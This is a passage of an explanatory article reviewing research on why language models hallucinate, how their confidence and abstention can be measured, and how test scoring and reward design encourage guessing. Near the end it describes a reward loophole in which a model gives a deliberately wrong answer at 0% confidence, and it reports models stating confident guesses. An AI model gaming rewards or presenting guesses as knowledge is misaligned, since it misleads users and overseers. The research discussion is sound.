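The second row of the table shows why abstaining avoids the minimum error rate set by the bound. Real text gives dates for these people, so a model that always outputs "I don't know" does not imitate the text. It gives high probability to every answer it produces, so δ rises to about 20% and the minimum disappears. The third row shows that a large δ does not in itself prevent errors, because a model that always outputs "1 January" is just as badly calibrated and is wrong almost every time.

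This is why Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that anyone could build a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, though it would answer very few questions. They attribute the hallucinations that survive post-training to a different cause, tests that reward guessing.

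*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, limits the argument further. They find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about systematic facts such as sums. Models have often invented books and articles, and real publications usually appear in many places, so these errors need some other explanation.

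The 20% figure is an illustration, not a measurement. The theorem has the same weakness as the Shakespeare estimate, because it assumes that people's questions are distributed like the training examples. Users who mostly ask about their own relatives would get more wrong answers than the singleton rate suggests. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors, but argue that errors in real text would raise the model's error rate.

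The theorem barely constrains the ideal machine. The machine already holds every recorded birthday, so it can use the singleton count only to learn about text that people have yet to write. It also doesn't have to imitate what it has read.

### Films and invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then had it generate 10,000 new ones. A record that paired a real film with the wrong director, for example, counted as a hallucination.

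As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of hallucinated records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%, but the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied between kinds of model, so they treat the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

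They then made some models less calibrated on purpose. They fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating a few of the biographies many times. In T5-small, a Google model from around 2020, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. But the same late repetition increased hallucination in two versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination in those models, but only by 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is, so the 8–10% reduction is probably more relevant to them.

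Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model concentrate on facts it has learned well, so it produces fewer that it can only guess. They warn that the model may also keep producing the repeated facts. These experiments support the link between rare facts and hallucination and confirm that a model can hallucinate less by becoming worse calibrated. But the models avoided errors by writing about other facts, which would be little help to someone asking about a particular schoolteacher.

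### A fair coin and an unknown fact

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who doesn't know a schoolteacher's birthday should also give a probability of about 50% that it falls on an even-numbered day of the month. A look at the teacher's birth certificate would settle the question about the birthday, but no amount of study will improve the forecast of the coin. Researchers call the uncertainty about the coin *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from chance, and the uncertainty about the birthday *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. A machine must be able to tell them apart to recognize when looking something up would help.

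One approach is to train a model to report how sure it is of its own probabilities. Instead of "50% heads", it might report "the chance of heads is between 20% and 80%". *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the usual ways of training a model to do this don't reward it for reporting its actual uncertainty.

Training gives the model a penalty, called a loss, for each prediction. For ordinary probabilities, the Brier score is a suitable loss, because a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true chance. The difficulty arises when the model must also report how sure it is of that chance. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a coin's chance of heads being 20% or 80%, and the training program scores this by averaging the Brier scores of the two possibilities. If the coin lands heads,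 the average is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. If the model had reported that the chance was certainly 50%, its score would have been 0.25. The scores are the same if the coin lands tails. Lower scores are better, so the model always does better by reporting certainty about the chance, whether it has seen ten tosses or a million.

Some researchers add a second penalty for being too certain, but the result depends on the size of that penalty. Bengs and colleagues prove that if the penalty is too small, the model still reports complete certainty, and if it is too large, the model never becomes certain of the right answer, however much data it gets. In their simulations, reported uncertainty could range from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (complete ignorance). A model with a tiny penalty reported 0 after ten tosses of a fair coin, while one with a large penalty still reported 4.9 after 100,000.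 An intermediate penalty gave a more sensible pattern, with uncertainty falling from 7.4 after ten tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. But the programmer chose that penalty, so the reported uncertainty depended partly on that choice.

They trace the problem to having nothing to check the report against. The tosses show how often the coin lands heads, but not how ignorant the model ought to be, which also depends on what it assumed beforehand. Someone who knows that nearly all coins are fair has less to learn from ten tosses than someone who has never seen a coin.

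Bengs and colleagues prove that two common kinds of loss will not by themselves make a model report its ignorance accurately, but the proofs don't cover every method. A Bayesian learner, which starts with explicit assumptions and updates them by the rules of probability, becomes more certain as data accumulate, though its reported ignorance is only as good as those assumptions. Researchers have also found signs of uncertainty inside models that nobody trained to report it.

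### Peeking at a second answer

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, avoid the problem by changing the data. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict the first without help, then the second after being shown the first. Their idea is that a student who knows the material gains nothing by copying from a neighbour.

Suppose one bag holds fair coins and another holds trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of trick coin apart gives heads a 50% chance for a coin from either bag. If a coin's first toss lands heads, the chance of heads on its second toss is still 50% for a fair coin but 100% for a trick coin. Seeing the first toss improves the prediction only for the trick coin, which shows that the model was missing information about that coin and not about the fair one.

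Johnson and colleagues turn this into a measure of confidence. They divide the probability the model assigns to an answer by the probability it assigns to the same answer after seeing someone else give it. The fair coin gets 50/50 = 1, and the trick coin gets 50/100 = 0.5. If the model's predictions of pairs of answers are calibrated, the chance that its answer is one a knowledgeable person would never give is at most 1 minus this number. For heads on a trick coin the limit is 50%, which matches the actual chance because half of the trick coins have no heads.

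The method is also useful when there are many correct ways to answer. Suppose someone asks about a distant digit of π, and people who know the digit reply "That's an even number" 10% of the time when it is even. A model that knows the digit is 6 gives this reply a 10% chance both before and after peeking, so its confidence is 1. A model that has no idea gives it a 5% chance before and 10% after, so its confidence is 0.5. The raw probabilities of 10% and 5% are both low because most of the doubt is about wording.

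Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on questions of this kind, with early digits appearing more often than late ones. They then sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements usually stayed within the predicted limit, and their measure picked out false statements at least as well as the other methods they tried. The measure sometimes gave a confidence above 1, which would be impossible for a calibrated model, and rarely, values of 10,000 or more.

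They also trained image classifiers to predict how people would label small, sometimes ambiguous photographs, each of which more than 50 people had labelled. A common way to estimate a model's ignorance is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Eight networks together estimated their average squared error at 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. The best model trained on pairs estimated 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052. The eight networks' predictions were closer together than their accuracy justified, as were the physicists' measurements of the speed of light.

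The method depends on having two independent answers from experts. The record contains many repeated answers, but often because one writer copied another. Copying would make the first answer help predict the second even when the answers were otherwise random, so the method would overstate how much the model had failed to learn. Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. In 1950, two biologists asked separately for the number of human chromosomes would both have said 48. A model trained on such pairs could predict the second answer without seeing the first, and its confidence would be close to 1. The method measures how well a model predicts what experts would say, so it cannot detect the experts' mistakes.

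### False, or only unfamiliar

When a learner that has read only true statements meets a statement it has never seen, the statement may be false, or it may be true but not have come up yet. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask when a learner could tell the difference.

They describe the problem as a game. There is a list of possible worlds, each with a set of true statements. An opponent picks one world and reveals its true statements one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually reveal every one. The learner, called a detector, can also check whether a given language model would produce a given statement. After each new statement, the detector must decide whether the model ever produces a false one. It succeeds if its verdict is right from some point onwards, however long that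 takes.

The main obstacle is that any set of true statements also fits a world in which those statements and others are all true. Suppose the true statements are numbers, and each possible world consists of the multiples of some number. If the real world is the even numbers, the detector receives 8, 2, 14 and so on, which also fit a world in which every whole number is true. In the real world, a model that produces only multiples of 4 produces no falsehoods, but a model that produces multiples of 3 does, because some of those are odd.

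A detector can succeed in this example, although Karbasi and colleagues claim that none can. It can assume that the smallest number it has seen so far generates all the others. Once 2 has appeared, this assumption is correct from then on, and the detector can check the model against it.

A different example does show the difficulty. Suppose a model lists a house at every whole number on a street, which may stop after any number of houses or go on for ever. The opponent reveals only house number 1, over and over. The detector must eventually report that the model is making houses up, since the street may have just one. The opponent then reveals number 2 and repeats it until the detector gives the same report, then number 3, and so on. If the street never ends, every house the model listed is real, yet the detector keeps returning to the wrong answer for ever. If the detector instead stops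 giving that report at some stage, the opponent can stop adding houses, and the detector will be wrong about a street that ends there.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible only when a learner could eventually work out from true statements alone which world it is in. The computer scientist Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which a learner can do this in 1980, and few collections of possible worlds meet it.

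Labelled falsehoods change the result. If the opponent reveals every statement, true and false, with a correct label, a detector can succeed for any list of worlds that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It only has to check whether the model produces any statement labelled false. Finding one proves that the model hallucinates. If the detector has found none so far, the model may still produce the next statement labelled false, so a favourable verdict always remains provisional.

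Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training with human feedback. The proof shows why corrections carry information that true text lacks, but it assumes that someone eventually labels every false statement correctly, which nobody can yet do for open questions. Even when labels are available, each may reveal little. Learning that the schoolteacher was not born on 29 August leaves 364 possible dates, and labels on other people's birthdays do not narrow them down.

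The negative result also applies only to a detector whose verdict must eventually become perfect, even when an opponent chooses the order of the evidence. A detector that was right 95% of the time would still be very useful. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could at least tell when hallucinations exceed some threshold. Besides unlabelled true statements, the record includes retractions, corrections, failed replications and books about popular myths, all of which identify particular claims as false. The ideal machine would therefore have many labelled falsehoods to learn from, but only those that somebody had already caught.

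### Knowing the shape of a gap

A learner can often know something about a missing fact without knowing the fact. It can be certain that the schoolteacher's birthday fell on one of 366 dates, which is enough for it to recognise that it does not know the date and to say so. It knows less about Shakespeare's unused words. The word counts suggest that he seldom had occasion to use them, but the learner cannot identify any of them from the counts.

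Where facts follow a pattern, a learner can sometimes predict what is missing. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev left a blank below aluminium in his table of the elements. From the surrounding elements, he predicted a metal with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 6 grams per cubic centimetre. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium, which has an atomic weight of about 70 and a density of 5.9. Mendeleev could do this because the properties of elements follow a pattern, which people's birthdays do not.

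The same table had no blank for argon, which makes up almost 1% of the air but which chemists identified only in the 1890s. The table left out argon's whole family of elements, so nothing in it suggested that this family was missing.

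## Signals of ignorance inside language models

A language model has no equivalent of Mendeleev's periodic table, in which missing elements appeared as blanks. Any signal that the model lacks a fact must be in the numbers it computes while processing the question. Researchers first looked for this signal in models' outputs, and later in the numbers themselves.

### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

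Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model answer a question and then judge its answer as "(A) True" or "(B) False", and they called the probability it gave to "True" P(True).

Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 worked examples before the question, it became reasonably well calibrated. Answers that the largest model (52 billion parameters) rated above 50% were then much more likely to be right than its answers in general. On short questions, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. If it had answered "Thomas Jefferson" twice and three other presidents once each, it could take that into account when judging "James Monroe".

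Larger models were better at judging themselves in almost every test. But models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from small models rather than large ones. This is probably because a capable model's mistakes are plausible, especially to the model that made them.

P(True) is a judgement about the world, because it concerns whether an answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The training target for each trivia question was the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. On new trivia questions, the predictions had an AUC of 0.86. A model trained only on trivia also predicted its success at arithmetic well (0.93), but its predictions were little better than chance (0.61) when it had to supply the last word of a passage.

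The predictions responded sensibly to new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

### Asking the same question ten times

The method of asking a question repeatedly needs no self-rating. The model chooses its words partly at random, and researchers group its answers by meaning and measure how widely they are spread over the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy:

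semantic entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. Suppose a model answers ten times where a novelist was born, naming Lyon eight times and Marseille twice. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72. It would be 0 if all ten answers named Lyon, and 3.32 if they named ten different towns.

The grouping matters because "Lyon", "in Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon" are different strings of text. If each string counted as a separate answer, a model that gave the same answer in ten different phrasings would also score 3.32, as if it were guessing.

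The method works when ignorance makes a model's answers vary. A model that has never read a schoolteacher's birthday and spreads its guesses over 365 dates will reveal its ignorance by giving different answers within two or three attempts. But the model in the previous section that always answers "1 January" would score 0, the same as a model that knew the date. So would a model trained on the biology books of 1950, which might give the same wrong answer as "48", "forty-eight" and "24 pairs" when asked how many chromosomes humans have. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that consistent errors can escape any method based on agreement.

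### Familiar names and a default refusal

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns, or *features*, are active mainly on text about one recognisable thing.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool to look for features that are active on names a model knows but not on names it doesn't, or the reverse. They asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

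Some features in the middle layers distinguished known names from unknown ones across all four types of name. One was active on "LeBron James" and the film "12 Angry Men". Another was active on made-up names, including the player "Wilson Brown", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

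To test whether the features affect behaviour, the team put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and changed the features while it was running. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every question, and it even declined one about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown.

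The interventions were large, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and their effects were weaker in the larger models. The team compared them with equally strong interventions along random features, which helps rule out the possibility that any large disturbance produces a refusal. The features under study came from the base model, before anyone had trained it to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have repurposed a distinction the model had already learned.

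The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. When a model answers correctly, certain components collect facts about a name and carry them to the point where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the unknown-name feature makes these components give less weight to the name, even when the model has learned facts about it.

Anthropic found a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller commercial models, which declines to answer by default. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that features for a "can't answer" response are active from the start, and that recognising a familiar name suppresses them. Anthropic calls this default counter-intuitive; one might expect a model to answer unless it detects a gap.

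This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. If somebody asks which primary school a famous actor attended and the training data didn't include the answer, the actor's name can still suppress the refusal, so the model names a plausible school. Lindsey and colleagues call these cases misfires and say they can cause hallucinations. The labels in the Gemma study don't rule out the same problem, since two right answers were enough for a player to count as known, however many other facts the model lacked.

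An active "I don't know" feature doesn't prove that the model lacks a fact, either. In a later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this kind of research, researchers asked a Claude model to play a child. The feature became more active on a question that the model could normally answer, which would make sense if the feature reflects what the character should say.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that indicate whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Using questions that an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had answered rather than declined, they searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one had an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on sentences like one saying that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It therefore responds to things that nobody has yet found out or disclosed,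 as well as to gaps in the model's own knowledge.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A model could contain a signal of ignorance that has little influence on what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in a four-phase experiment with 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. One question was who had won a certain engineering award in 2010, and the wrong options ranged from a plausible Japanese name to "Golden Gate".

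In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen option. They used other questions to rescale these probabilities to match its accuracy. The rescaled confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.90.

In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions much better than the difficulty of the question did. The team measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options reordered. In a statistical model that included confidence, difficulty and several other factors, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any other factor. An extra 10 points of confidence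 lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

Even so, confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, and GPT-4o did not use its confidence very well. Being able to abstain reduced its wrong answers by 229, from 363 to 134, but reduced its right answers by 337, from 637 to 300. It answered 434 questions with 69% accuracy, and should have done much better by answering the 434 on which it was most confident. The instructions may have contributed by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

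In the third phase, the team altered a model's internal activity. They used Google's Gemma 3 27B because they needed access to the model's internal numbers. Using only questions the model had answered correctly, they averaged its activity on 25 where it was confident and on 25 where it was not, then took the difference between the two averages. Without intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of 500 other questions. Adding the difference to its activity lowered this rate to 7%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. The changes were small, at most 6% of the size of the model's normal activity.

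Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of this effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how much confidence the model required. This is good evidence that the pattern controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. They chose their 50 questions by subtracting the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer. The pattern was therefore partly a measure of the tendency to abstain, which makes it less surprising that adding or subtracting the pattern changed that tendency.

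In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. Its first-phase confidence affected its decisions about as much as the threshold did, while question difficulty had almost no effect. But GPT-4o did not apply the threshold literally, because when its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers rewrote the instructions and picked the best of 20 versions. A model can thus have a usable confidence signal but act on it only when the instructions are worded in certain ways.

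### Reading its own state or judging from outside

A teacher can often predict which exam questions a pupil will get wrong just from knowing which questions are hard. A model might predict its own mistakes in the same way, without detecting anything about itself.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge in particular, using two models of the same design trained on different text. They looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's estimated chance of answering correctly was 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's was 48% on the questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right. Each model's confidence therefore partly reflected its own knowledge, but the differences were only five and seven percentage points.

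Each model was also trained to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A did, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.85, but both models scored 0.86 when predicting model A's successes. The models had probably learned mostly to predict how hard a question was.

In the 2026 experiment, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its first-phase answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models they helped predict abstention even after the researchers had taken the probabilities into account. The team could also predict the ratings and the probabilities, each largely independently of the other, from Gemma's activity just before it answered.

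They suggest that models evaluate their answers separately from producing them, but say that their results do not prove this. The model saw the question, the options and its answer when it gave its verbal rating, so it could have judged the answer as any other reader of the same text would. Gemma's internal activity also revealed little about whether it was right. The best prediction from this activity had an AUC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from its answer probabilities.

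Better evidence that models can read their own internal states comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Anthropic added the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's activity, then asked the model about its state. In some conditions, models detected the added concept and named it correctly, which they could not have done from the conversation alone. But they succeeded only some of the time, and detecting an artificially added concept is different from detecting that a fact is missing.

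The link between a model's internal signals and its reports can also be weak. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it did not know. The features that strongly affected its refusals changed this answer only a little.

### Turning confidence into a rule

*Conformal abstention* is a way to decide when to accept a model's answer. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with any score that should be higher when a model is less sure. They compute it for a set of questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and use the results to choose a cutoff. The model then answers a new question only if the score is below the cutoff.

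Suppose the calibration set has 999 questions, of which the model gets 600 right, and the user wants answers to half of all questions. The cutoff is the 500th lowest score. If 420 of the 500 answers at or below the cutoff are right, the user might expect about 84% of future answers to be right. Xu and colleagues derive a lower limit:

chance that a given answer is right ≥ (share of right answers kept × share of all answers that are right) ÷ share of questions answered

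After small corrections for the size of the set, this is 0.699 × 0.601 ÷ 0.501, or about 83.8%. A useless score would have kept only about 300 of the 600 right answers, and the limit would have been about 60%, the model's accuracy without any filter. The rule therefore cannot add information to a poor signal, but it shows the user how poor the signal is.

The stated figure is an average over all questions. A model that is right 84% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time about capital cities and 40% about schoolteachers. The derivation also assumes that the 60% accuracy on the calibration set is exact, but with 999 questions it could easily be off by a percentage point or two.

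The main assumption is *exchangeability*, which here means that the new question could just as well have been one of the calibration questions. A cutoff chosen on pub-quiz questions therefore has no guarantee for medical ones. Open questions cannot be used for calibration because they have no checked answers.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on three small models and six sets of questions. Their score measures how strongly a model's stored knowledge changes its internal activity as it forms an answer, and whether the resulting activity resembles its activity on questions it got right. With this score, 75% of the answers the models gave were right on average, more than with any competing score. However, their method had the advantage of learning from answers labelled right or wrong.

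Terven and colleagues used new trivia questions to test two ways of choosing which answers from an open model, Qwen3-14B, to show. The first used the model's P(True), with a correction fitted on 500 earlier trivia questions. It showed answers to 20.2% of the new questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The second used a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers. It showed answers to 30.9% of the new questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

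They next applied both methods, without adjusting them, to questions that people had typed into Google. Their scoring rule penalised wrong answers heavily. The trained selector still did better than P(True), but it scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their correction had no conformal guarantee, but a conformal cutoff would also have lost its guarantee when the questions changed.

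### When the error is the familiar thing

All of these signals might measure only how familiar a claim is. If so, an error that everyone repeats, such as the old belief that humans have 48 chromosomes, would produce the same signals as a fact.

Kadavath and colleagues concede that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what humans say. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Xu and colleagues used it in testing Gemma 3 4B. The table gives the AUC for three signals on TruthfulQA and three sets of more ordinary factual questions.

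| Signal | Natural Questions | Simple Questions | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in meaning (semantic entropy) | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Self-rated truth, P(True) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Xu and colleagues' trained score | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Agreement between answers helped identify correct ones on the ordinary questions but not on the misconceptions, as the objection predicts. The team tested on only a tenth of TruthfulQA's roughly 800 questions, so the true value may be 0.5 rather than 0.44. In either case, consistency on the misconceptions was no sign that an answer was right.

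P(True), by contrast, was the weakest of the three signals on the ordinary questions but did fairly well on the misconceptions. When asked directly, the small model often rated a popular myth it had produced as doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in 2022: their largest model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA as long as it could see the possible answers before choosing. These results count against the claim that every signal only measures familiarity.

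The likely explanation is that people publish corrections to popular myths. The record repeats the claim about knuckles many times, but it also contains articles that debunk it, and a model is trained on both. The trained score had a further advantage because it was trained on graded answers to other TruthfulQA questions.

A test can only include misconceptions that somebody has already discovered. In 1950, no articles debunked the belief that humans have 48 chromosomes, so good results on TruthfulQA are weak evidence that a model would avoid errors of that kind. These errors matter most for the ideal machine, because it already holds every known fact and so has no missed facts for such signals to detect.

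A signal inside a model could distinguish a true number from a false one only if something else in the training text conflicted with the false one. Suppose two identical models learn from the same library, except that one copy gives a false number of chromosomes wherever the other gives the true number, and nothing else in the library bears on it. Training would treat both numbers the same way, so the models would be equally confident, and no signal inside them could show which one had learned the truth. The signals could differ if the library also contained, for example, a table of cell counts that a careful reader could add up to find that the false number was wrong.

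## Why systems guess, and training that rewards admitting ignorance

Language models often answer a question even when there are clear signs that they don't know the answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, which was a sign that it didn't know. None of the dates was in autumn, when his birthday falls.

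Pretraining explains part of why systems guess. The singleton-rate bound implies that a base model that imitates real text will state birthdays for people it has never read about. Post-training could teach the model to stop, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because developers want their models to score well on tests that reward guessing.

### Tests on which guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. So guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

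Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of them right, and scores 70. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher, even though it gave 30 wrong answers and the first gave none.

To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, or standard tests, including GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software. Nine of the ten mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, on which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Ten is a small sample, but the argument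 is mainly about the popular benchmarks that developers compete on. Kalai and colleagues expect little from new tests designed to catch hallucinations, because a model that gains points on one such test by abstaining will lose points on the nine benchmarks that give no credit for it.

The argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of any model's guessing results from it. The scoring may influence models indirectly, when developers choose between versions partly by their benchmark scores. Training can also apply the same scoring directly. Developers train *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer, by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program scores them (usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

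### Confidence before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can damage calibration is a pair of charts OpenAI published in 2023. They show how often GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were right at each probability the model assigned. The probabilities matched the results well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the charts do not show what caused the change. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on human ratings, and raters who prefer confident answers could have the same effect as right-or-wrong scoring. Kalai and colleagues point out that post-training also reduced hallucination. A model can therefore become less calibrated while making fewer mistakes.

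In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested right-or-wrong scoring more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. In training, it got 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

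The trained model got 63.0% of new HotpotQA questions right, up from 39.7% before training. Damani and colleagues then had it rate its confidence and calculated its *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error was 0.37, the same as the share of answers it got wrong. Its AUC was 0.50, meaning its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. These figures imply that its stated confidence was almost 100% for nearly every answer.

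The model was already far too confident before it was trained with right-or-wrong scoring. When asked for percentages, it had a calibration error of 0.53. After training, the error fell on HotpotQA, mainly because the model got more questions right. On six other sets of questions, where its accuracy barely changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Right-or-wrong scoring does not correct overconfidence because the reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence.

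### Making wrong answers cost points

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t and tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, then

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

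At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should decline. A model that is 90% sure would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. At t = 0 there is no penalty, as in the usual right-or-wrong scoring.

Some exams for people have used such penalties. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That corresponds to t = 0.2, the chance of picking the right option at random.

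Researchers had already penalised wrong answers in specialised tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same and to state the penalty in the instructions. Without a stated penalty, a developer cannot know how cautious the model should be. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do best at every penalty level by abstaining more as the penalty rises. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a test that states its penalty an "open rubric" evaluation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*.

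Such a test would also show whether a model can adjust its caution to the stated stakes. GPT-4o did so only roughly in the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier.

Penalizing wrong answers removes the reward for guessing but gives the model no new information about whether it is right. A model trained on the biology books of 1950 would still answer that humans have 48 chromosomes, even at a confidence threshold of t = 0.9.

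### Rewarding an accurate percentage

Instead of teaching a model when to decline, Damani and colleagues had it always answer and state a confidence, and they rewarded it for both:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 60% confidence scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and a wrong one scores 0 − 0.6² = −0.36. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence scores −1.

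If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence q, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when the model states the true chance, q = p, and the reward is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some ways of rewarding confidence lack this property. If the reward were only the squared penalty, a model could give an answer that was certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Adding the point for a right answer removes this loophole if the penalty is squared, but not if it is logarithmic, another standard way to score probabilities. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average about −0.31 for an honest attempt with 30% confidence, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

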